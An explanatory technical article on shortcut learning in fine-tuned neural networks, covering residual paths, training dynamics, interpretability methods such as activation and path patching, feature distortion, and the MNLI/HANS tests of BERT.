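# Shortcut circuits in fine-tuned networks: whether fine-tuning can bypass intermediate computation and what that implies for generalisation

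## Shortcuts, circuits and what it means to bypass a computation

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a narrower task. It usually makes the network better at that task, but sometimes in a way nobody intended. Suppose a developer wants a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and one actor's name appears almost only in the positive training reviews. The model can then classify those reviews correctly by treating the name as a sign of a positive review. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted names like this in the data used to train a classifier based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that the classifier came to rely on them. Such a classifier is likely to mislabel a negative review that criticises the same actor's performance.

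The network may be unable to work out that the critic is complaining, or it may still be able to, as it was before fine-tuning, but base its answer on the name anyway. The second case is a *bypass*, in which the network produces an answer without using a relevant *intermediate computation*, meaning a quantity it can work out on the way to the answer. The term covers both skipping the computation and carrying it out without using the result. The developer mainly needs to know whether the ability exists, because reconnecting an existing ability should be easier than teaching a missing one.

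### Shortcut learning

The actor's name is a *shortcut cue*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The usual definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. Standard benchmarks are *in-distribution*, meaning that their test examples come from the same source as the training examples. The harder tests are *out-of-distribution* (OOD), with inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

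"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. Testing the network on new pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it learned, because all three give the right answer. When the stars and moons appear in other places, the network's accuracy falls to chance, so it had learned location.

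This definition describes only behaviour. It doesn't specify how the network carries out its rule or whether a better rule was available to it. The toy network was trained only on stars and moons, so there is little reason to think it could recognise shapes but didn't use that ability. A language model already trained on a large part of the internet, however, may have a relevant ability that it doesn't use.

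### Paths through a transformer

*Pretraining* trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. To do this well, the model has to compute many intermediate results, such as who did what to whom in a sentence or which state a city is in. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights by imitating examples, by comparing better answers with worse ones, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for its output.

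Most of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector $h$ that it reads. Each adds its output to it:

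$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing, and what one layer writes into it stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each possible next token. A review classifier compares the logits of its two labels.

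Because every block adds and none replaces, information can skip blocks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked out what follows from this for image-recognition networks with the same additive design. Write $y_0$ for the input and $f_i$ for the $i$-th block, so that $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. For three blocks, repeated substitution gives

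$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

The input $y_0$ occurs eight times on the right-hand side, and each occurrence marks one path from input to output. One path passes through no blocks, three pass through one, three through two, and one through all three. With $n$ blocks, the data can enter or skip each one, which makes $2^n$ paths, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of them pass through exactly $k$ blocks. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of two blocks each, so it has 24 blocks and about 16.8 million paths. Counting the attention heads separately would give even more. A *short path* has few processing steps.

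Deleting a block removes half of the paths. Veit and colleagues deleted individual blocks from a trained network with 54 blocks, and for most blocks the accuracy hardly changed. When they deleted any single layer from VGG, an older design in which all data flows through every layer in turn, accuracy fell to chance.

The paths are not separate networks, though. In the equation above, $f_2$ acts on the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$, and because $f_2$ is nonlinear, we generally can't divide its output into a part due to $y_0$ and a part due to $f_1(y_0)$. A short path can also end late in the network, as when a head in the last layer reads something that the first layer wrote. The main path that Eshuijs and colleagues traced from the actor's name was of this kind.

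### A simple cue, a short path, a skipped computation

People who say a model "takes a shortcut" may mean that the cue is simple, that the path is short, or that the network skipped an intermediate computation it had available. Each can be true without the others, but all three could be true at once in the review classifier, which is probably why people conflate them.

The star-and-moon network relied on a very simple cue, but its path was no shorter than any other. It was an ordinary three-layer network without skip connections, and all paths through such a network have the same length. As far as anyone knows, it also had no shape detector to skip. In a transformer, even a simple cue can take several steps to detect. For example, to detect that the second sentence repeats the words of the first, the network has to compare words across the two sentences and pool the results.

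A short path can be sound. One example is what Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, which runs from a token's vector straight to the logits without entering any block. It helps a model predict "Obama" after "Barack". The preceding word is legitimate evidence for the next one, and the prediction needs no intermediate step. The input in this example is very simple, but a short path can also carry a complicated relation. One wide MLP layer could store a table of thousands of arbitrary product codes and their prices, which no simple rule captures.

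Finally, a network can skip a computation without relying on a simple cue or a short path. Suppose it is asked for the capital of the state that contains Chicago. It may be able to get from Chicago to Illinois and from Illinois to Springfield, yet still reach "Springfield" without using Illinois, by adding up weak associations with many words of the question over most of its layers.

A network bypasses a computation only when it skips it, which it can do to varying degrees. Contributions add up in the residual stream, so several paths can affect the same answer at once. Suppose the actor's name raises the score for "positive" by 2.0 while the network's processing of the complaint lowers it by 1.5. The classifier wrongly answers "positive", but the name has outweighed the intermediate computation without bypassing it. The network still computed the critic's opinion, and a harsher review would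 have changed its answer.

### What fine-tuning might change

Fine-tuning could change a pretrained network in at least four relevant ways. It might build a new short path, such as one from the actor's name to the label "positive" where none existed before. It might strengthen a path inherited from pretraining. Pretraining text may well have mentioned a popular actor mostly alongside praise, so that the name already pushed the output slightly towards "positive" and fine-tuning increased the effect. It might leave the computation of the critic's opinion unchanged and add a thin transformation that alters only the last step, which converts that opinion into the developer's label. Or it might improve the long path itself, for example by making the network better at recognising sarcasm.

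These possibilities should look different when researchers compare a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights) from before fine-tuning with one from after. A newly built path should have no effect in the earlier checkpoint, whereas an inherited path should have a small effect there and a larger one later. If fine-tuning added only a thin transformation, nearly everything upstream should look the same, and undoing a small late change should restore the old behaviour. If fine-tuning improved the long path, the intermediate result should be more accurate, and the answer should depend on it at least as much as before. One training run may do several of these things.

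A thin transformation that takes the result of an existing computation as its input doesn't bypass that computation, though the outputs alone can suggest serious damage. For example, if the last step flips the label assigned to a review, every answer is wrong even though the computation that interprets the review is intact.

It is hard to tell a new path from an inherited one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a network represents a feature. The rotated feature may then appear new in comparisons that break activations down into lists of features. They also point to cases in which the components that carry out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm persists.

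### What each measurement can show

Researchers need more than one tool to show that fine-tuning caused a bypass. To show the bypass itself, they have to establish that the network can perform the intermediate computation and that its answer does not depend on that computation. To attribute the bypass to fine-tuning, they also have to compare the network with its checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

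A *conflict test* uses inputs on which the shortcut cue and the correct rule point to different answers, such as a hostile review of a film with the beloved actor in it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a picture that combines the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks label an elephant. The result shows which feature prevails, whereas a general drop in OOD accuracy could also come from unfamiliar vocabulary or longer inputs. It does not show how the network reached its answer. A network that fails the test may never have computed the right answer, may have computed it but not used it, or may have used it but had it outweighed by the shortcut, as with the scores of 2.0 and 1.5. Passing the test does not identify the mechanism either, because two models with identical inputs and outputs can carry out radically different computations, as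 Barez and colleagues stress.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, for instance to predict whether the critic liked the film. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A successful probe therefore cannot rule out a bypass. A flexible enough probe may even compute the label itself, so careful studies also train it on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. A failed probe proves little too, since the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

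In *ablation*, researchers remove a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measure how much the behaviour suffers. A large drop indicates that the behaviour needs that component, at least on the inputs tested. In the reverse experiment, they keep a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections, and replace everything outside it to test whether the circuit is enough by itself. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. If an answer survives when researchers ablate whatever computes the critic's opinion, that is evidence for a bypass. It is weak evidence on its own, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by a backup route. Removing single blocks from the 54-block network, for example, did little harm.

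*Activation patching* replaces activations instead of removing them. It overwrites some activations during one run with activations from an earlier run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers then run the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. The same method can test whether a network uses the middle step of the Chicago question. If the answer depends on the state, replacing the network's representation of Illinois with one of Texas should shift the answer from Springfield towards Austin.

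Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different output measures and ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about which components are important. Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on several places together. In an idealised setting, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that 30% of the dimensions of a class of hypotheses are undetectable with two places, and 71.4% with five.

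*Path patching* restricts the swap to chosen connections, which makes it the closest match to a claim about paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it on a network with two blocks, whose output is $f_2(f_1(x) + x) + f_1(x) + x$. They give each occurrence of the input its own copy:

$$f_2\big(f_1(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_1(x_1) + x_0$$

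Replacing only $x_3$ with a different input changes the input to the path that runs through both blocks and leaves the other three paths alone. If the output stays the same, the long path did not matter for that pair of inputs. To score a hypothesis about which paths matter, they replace the input to all the other paths and measure how much the output changes. A score of 100% means the output did not change, and 0% means the hypothesis does no better than one on which none of the paths under study matter. Their first hypothesis about how a two-layer transformer continues a repeated phrase followed a well-known account of the mechanism and explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding further paths raised this to 48.6%.

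Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also stress that such a result holds for the dataset the researchers used and may not carry over to another. This matters for shortcuts because a path that accounts for the classifier's answers on ordinary reviews, where the actor's name and the critic's opinion agree, may not account for its answers on reviews where the two conflict. Researchers therefore have to trace the paths on those reviews too.

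## Why training might favour the shorter path

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes every weight in the direction that reduces error on the training examples. This rule does not itself favour short paths or simple cues. If fine-tuning tends to produce shortcuts, the reason must be which weights change fastest early on and what happens to the others once most of the error has gone. Theorists have studied both questions, but mostly in networks that are far simpler than a language model and start from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which could weaken the argument that training favours shortcuts, or even reverse it.

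### How much gradient each path carries

In the 54-block image network from the previous section, more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the first layer along paths of each length. They sent the gradient backwards through $k$ randomly chosen blocks, let it skip the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each $k$. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied the gradient size for each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

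Simple arithmetic reproduces this result. Suppose each block shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its size. All paths through exactly $k$ blocks then contribute in proportion to

$$\binom{54}{k}\left(\tfrac14\right)^k$$

Paths 27 blocks long are the most numerous, but the shrinkage makes the product peak at 10 or 11 blocks. About 98% of the total lies between 5 and 17 blocks.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that it never used the long paths in training. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

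This makes it plausible that networks learn short paths first, but it's weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Veit and colleagues trained their image networks from scratch and counted path length from the input, whereas fine-tuning may only have to connect an existing intermediate result to the answer. If a language model has already computed a film critic's opinion by block 15 of 24, the weights that could use this result sit near the output, and the gradient can reach them through few blocks. Only this short part of the long route from review to label has to change. The gradient has to reach further back only if the network needs to compute the opinion more accurately.

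### Races between pathways

Paths also affect one another's learning, because they all reduce the same error. Once one path has fitted the training data, little error remains to change the others. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes this as a race. It studies gated deep linear networks, which are linear except for gates that switch parts of the network on or off for different inputs, because their learning equations can be solved. Other things being equal, a path learns faster if its input correlates strongly with the desired output. A weight also learns faster if it lies on many paths, because each path adds to its gradient.

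The second effect favours shared computations. In one task, the network had to map each of several input domains to each of several output domains. It could use a separate pathway for every combination or one hidden representation common to all. The shared solution developed faster and came to dominate, and it worked on combinations absent from training. This happened reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations.

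The most shared pathway therefore wins this race, and it need not be the shortest. During pretraining, sharing should help intermediate computations, since knowing who did what to whom improves the prediction of many different continuations. A narrow fine-tuning task may remove that advantage, because there is only one output to learn. This is an extrapolation, though, because the result depends on small initial weights. When Saxe and colleagues started from large random weights, the networks fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the others. A pretrained network's initial weights are neither small nor random, so the theory doesn't strictly cover it.

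For path length itself, the closest theory is more recent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed parallel linear pathways of different depths whose outputs add up. Take a pathway of $L$ layers with the same weight $w$ in each. Its overall strength is $\sigma = w^L$, and the gradient on any one of its weights is proportional to

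$$w^{L-1} = \sigma^{(L-1)/L}$$

If two pathways both start at a strength of 0.001, this factor is 0.01 for a depth of 3 and about 0.0027 for a depth of 7. The shallower pathway grows faster and, if the training steps are small, ends up carrying nearly all of the signal.

Large training steps overshoot solutions that put the whole signal in one pathway, because these solutions lie in narrow valleys of the error surface. Kim and Lee showed that the resulting oscillations move part of the signal into the deeper pathway, although the shallow one keeps the larger share. Fine-tuning typically uses small steps, so the small-step result may be more relevant, but both results assume that the pathways start out weak.

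Networks don't always learn a simple solution faster than a complicated one. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave a small network a task with two perfect solutions. It could combine the first two inputs nonlinearly (the "exclusive or" function), or it could read the answer from the third input, whose values for the two classes lay $2\Delta$ apart. They calculated how long each solution would take to learn and found that the network behaved like the faster one. The crossover came at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. Below that, the network learned a nonlinear boundary because the third input's signal was too weak, even though that input alone still separated the classes perfectly.

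### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Experiments with stronger cues have given more lopsided results. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. They defined a feature as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. Their simplest feature needed a single threshold, while in their complex features the two classes alternated in five or seven bands along a line.

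When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling its values between examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect. Four standard image networks showed the same pattern on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. They relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

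In another experiment, which is closer to the case of the actor's name, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% predictive and left the seven-band features perfectly predictive. The networks still did not use the bands, and they scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, which is more than the simple feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the bands and scored 100% on new examples.

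Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations like these use partly artificial data because nobody has a general definition of a feature. The experiments also started from untrained networks, which had no band detector to bypass. They therefore show that a cue can stop a network from acquiring an ability, but not whether it can stop a network from using an ability it already has.

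One explanation of the bias is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Most classifiers train on a logistic loss (also called cross-entropy). For a label $y = \pm1$ and a network output $f$, the loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and the example affects the gradient with weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

When $f=0$, the network's output favours neither class and the weight is 0.5. Once a cue has raised $yf$ to 3, the network classifies the example correctly and the weight is 0.047, so every other feature in that example receives less than a tenth of the original signal.

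In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which reduces the benefit of becoming very confident from one feature. They tested it by training networks to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour cue, and it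 scored 9.4% when colour was the only cue. But it had also learned the digits' shapes, which usually outweighed colour when both were present.

This dataset doesn't demonstrate starvation cleanly, because a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. Shape predicts only 75% of the training labels, and colour predicts them better. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test environment to choose their settings. Their experiment on celebrity photographs avoids the first problem. An ordinary network classified hair colour with 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2%.

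### A worked example with two paths

A model with two weights shows how these effects might play out in fine-tuning. Let the network's output be

$$f = a\,s + g\,b\,c$$

The label $y$, the shortcut cue $s$ and the intermediate result $c$ are each either $+1$ or $-1$. In the training data, $s$ agrees with $y$ 95% of the time and $c$ always does. Fine-tuning adjusts $a$, the weight on the cue, and $g$, the weight on the intermediate result, both of which start at zero. The fixed number $b$ measures how strongly the pretrained network already represents $c$.

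At the start $f=0$, so every example has a weight of 0.5. The gradient step of size 1 on the logistic loss gives

$$a = 0.5\times(0.95-0.05) = 0.45, \qquad g = 0.5\,b$$

Now reverse the cue, so that $s=-1$ while $c=+1$ and the right answer is positive. The output is

$$f = -0.45 + 0.5\,b^2$$

With $b=1$ this is $+0.05$, which is right, but with $b=0.1$ it is $-0.445$, which is wrong. An intermediate result that is ready for use can therefore outweigh the cue after one step only if it is strong, with the break-even point at $b \approx 0.95$. $b$ enters squared because a weak result both slows the growth of $g$ and reduces the effect of whatever $g$ the network has learned.

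Further training with $b=0.1$ shows the effect of starvation. The cue's weight rises towards $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$, where any further increase would raise the loss on the 5% of examples the cue gets wrong by as much as it lowers the loss on the other 95%. By then the gradient on $g$ has fallen from $0.5b$ to $0.095b$, but it never reaches zero because the cue still gets the exceptions wrong. The influence of the intermediate result therefore grows slowly and exceeds the cue's after roughly 2,400 steps. A developer who stops after a few hundred steps gets a classifier that still follows the cue.

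This recovery depends on the exceptions, the training examples in which the cue disagrees with the label. If there are none, the intermediate result's contribution stays at exactly $b^2$ times the cue's, however long training lasts, and for any $b$ below 1 the network gets every reversed example wrong. Even when there are exceptions, a large network can memorise them, as the networks of Shah and colleagues probably did, and this removes the error that would otherwise have strengthened $g$.

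Even when the cue outweighs the intermediate result, that result still affects the output, because $g$ is still above zero. Real fine-tuning can also change $b$, and real networks have many cues and intermediate results.

### What pretraining changes

The case against a general preference for short paths is that pretraining makes $b$ large for many useful quantities, so most of the long path already exists and takes little further training to learn. Two results on linear networks support this. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) reports that deep linear networks with suitable starting weights learn only a finite amount more slowly than shallow ones, whatever their depth, and identifies large initial strengths as crucial for learning quickly. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), temporarily handicapping one of two pathways early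 in training led the other to learn more of the feature, and the effect grew with depth. Pretraining may give intermediate computations a similar head start over a cue that is new to the network.

For language models, the relevant quantity is *extractability*, or how easily a probe can recover a feature. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a feature's extractability after pretraining and the amount of evidence for it in the fine-tuning data predict how much it influences a fine-tuned model's decisions. These correspond roughly to $b$ and the share of exceptions in the worked example. On this view, a model relies more on whichever feature is easier to extract, which may be the cue or the intended feature.

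Probe accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because two features may both allow 99% accuracy even though one takes far more data or a far more complicated probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed instead measuring description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of extraction as well as the final accuracy.

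Pretraining can also change which kind of feature a model relies on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tests this on versions of RoBERTa, a language model, pretrained on different amounts of data. After checking that the models represented both linguistic and surface features, the researchers fine-tuned them on ambiguous sentences that fitted a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well. The models favoured the linguistic rule only after abundant pretraining, although they had learned to represent linguistic features much earlier. A fine-tuned model may therefore rely on a surface cue even when it can extract the linguistic feature.

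*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that the preference for a simple cue also depends on the size of the training set. It treats learning as compression, where the best solution minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A simple cue takes few bits to describe, but its errors add up as the data grows. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the corrections take about 0.29 bits per example. An intended rule that took 1,000 bits more to describe would then become the better choice after about 3,500 examples. Pretraining should lower this threshold, because a rule that reuses an existing intermediate result takes fewer bits to describe. The theory correctly predicted which feature trained networks mainly relied on at each dataset size, although the networks shifted gradually between features and the theory predicts a sharp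 switch.

### How a new output layer distorts good features

Fine-tuning can damage an existing computation even when the data contains no shortcut cue. When developers turn a pretrained network into a classifier, they usually replace its output layer, or *head*, with one that has random weights. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to the rest of the network while the new head learns. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all weights, with *linear probing*, which trains only the head.

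Suppose, for example, that the right answer is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the network computes $v\,(B_1x_1 + B_2x_2)$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with $B_1=B_2=1$, and the new head starts at $v=0$. In all the fine-tuning data, $x_2=0$.

Linear probing raises $v$ to 1, which gives the right answer for every input. Ordinary fine-tuning changes $B_1$ at the same time as $v$. With very small steps, the difference $B_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its initial value of 1, and training ends when $vB_1=1$. The solution is $v\approx0.79$ and $B_1\approx1.27$. Nothing has changed $B_2$, because $x_2$ was always zero. The network now computes

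$$x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$$

It fits the training distribution perfectly but fails when $x_2$ matters. If $v$ had started at 1, training would have had no error to correct and would have left $B_1$ unchanged.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues generalises this to a two-layer linear network with $k$ features, trained on squared error with infinitesimally small steps. It assumes that the training inputs leave many directions of the input space uncovered and that the OOD inputs extend into them. At every moment of fine-tuning, the OOD error $L_{\text{ood}}$ then satisfies

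$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

$\varphi$ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ compares the pretrained features with the directions missing from training, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ describes how much the OOD inputs vary in their least varied direction, and $w_\star$ is the correct overall rule. The bound doesn't establish any error if the head starts out right, because $\varphi$ is zero, or if the features are poor, because $\epsilon$ is large. Where it does establish an error, stopping early can't remove it, because the bound holds throughout training. With nearly ideal features, linear probing does far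 better than fine-tuning on OOD inputs.

Kumar and colleagues then tested deep image networks on ten OOD datasets, some of which shared training data:

| Method | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning all weights was thus about 2 points better in-distribution and 7 points worse OOD than training only the head. The OOD gap varied a great deal between datasets, and three of them account for most of it. On one of these, which used sketches for training and photographs, clip art and paintings for testing, fine-tuning all weights reached 55.5% accuracy and training only the head reached 79.7%. Fine-tuning all weights did better on the two datasets whose test images closely imitated the training data, as the theory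 predicts. It also did better on OOD animal pictures, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues started from a network with worse pretrained features.

In a test of the mechanism on one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution (OOD) images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Stopping fine-tuning at the point of best OOD accuracy narrowed the accuracy gap but did not close it (61.3% against 67.1%).

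The two-stage remedy in the last row of the table first trains only the head, then fine-tunes all the weights. Because the second stage starts with a good head, the features need to change much less. On the same dataset, they moved about a twentieth as far. Kumar and colleagues' proof that the remedy prevents distortion covers only perfect features, for which training the head alone would already be enough, and the evidence for imperfect features is experimental.

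Distortion differs from a bypass because the network in the small example still uses the pretrained feature, but scales part of it wrongly. The result also matters less for a chatbot that keeps its pretrained output layer during fine-tuning than for a classifier with a new one. Still, distorted features are another possible cause of poor OOD accuracy.

### Whether old and new circuits read the same thing

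The arguments so far treat the intermediate result as one quantity that a new circuit either uses or bypasses. Adam Newgas and Lucius Bushnaq debated a complication in an online forum. Suppose a model has no single internal direction for "elephant" and instead recognises elephants by a bundle of attributes, such as grey, big and mammal. A circuit that encodes elephants' fear of mice checks for this bundle. Developers then fine-tune the model on data where the Scrabble scores of animal names matter but animals' fears never come up.

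Newgas argued that the old circuit would still detect the original bundle of attributes, while new circuits might detect the same attributes plus "scores highly in Scrabble". It would then be hard to describe the model using an interpretability tool that had labelled the first bundle "elephant", because the model's circuits would no longer all represent elephants the same way.

Bushnaq accepted that a tool should not treat the two bundles as identical, but replied that a dedicated elephant direction can drift in the same way. Fine-tuning may add features whose directions lie too close to the elephant direction and interfere with it. Moving the elephant direction slightly would reduce the interference, but while new circuits would read the new direction, an old circuit might still read the old one. Training might also update the old circuit, since this would lower the error, but Bushnaq noted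 that the same pressure would apply to a circuit that reads a bundle. In his view, a tool can handle either case if it is precise enough to measure the discrepancy.

The exchange was a thought experiment, and neither side measured how far directions drift in practice, but it affects how researchers should test for a bypass. Suppose they find the elephant direction in the original model and patch along it in the fine-tuned one. If the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old, the new circuit's input changes by 90% of the expected amount. If the similarity is 0.2, the input changes by only 20%, and the researchers could conclude that the circuit doesn't use the elephant information when it is reading it along a different direction. To avoid this mistake, they would have to locate the intermediate result again in the fine-tuned model before testing whether the answer depends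 on it.

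## Behavioural tests: models that have the right information and ignore it

The best-known tests of whether fine-tuned language models fail to use information they have date from 2019 and 2020. Most of them used BERT, a Google model that was among the strongest at the time but is tiny by today's standards. The researchers looked only at the models' answers, but they could still learn something about what information the models had by varying the training data.

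### MNLI and HANS

In *natural language inference* (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first entails the second (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set, MNLI, contains about 393,000 pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and when they needed an entailed sentence, they probably often saved effort by reusing the premise's words. Word overlap therefore became a shortcut cue for entailment.

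McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label was "entailment" in 2,158 of them and something else in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise had a negation and the hypothesis did not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly with a second shortcut that links negation to contradiction.

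They then built HANS, a conflict test of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. It targets three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. Half of the pairs are entailed, so the heuristic gives the right answer, and half are not. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and as follows on HANS:

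| The heuristic answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where this is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
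| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The non-entailed pairs are not simply harder. Crowdworkers who took the test got 77% of them right and 75% of the entailed ones.

BERT scored 0% on some of the easiest pairs, in which the hypothesis merely swapped the subject and object of the premise. McCoy and colleagues argued that BERT probably could tell subjects from objects, because earlier work had found the same pretrained model good at matching verbs to their subjects. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset had removed this ability. The argument is plausible but indirect, because the earlier work tested BERT before it was fine-tuned on MNLI.

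### One hundred runs of the same fine-tuning

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, from 0% to 66%. The models varied less on the other two heuristics, where none got more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs or 24% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right.

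The MNLI data therefore barely determine which solution a model learns. A model that got all 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy, far less than the ordinary variation between runs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves) that are about equally good on MNLI, and that which one a model reaches depends on chance. A later analysis of the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lie in separate basins of the error surface.

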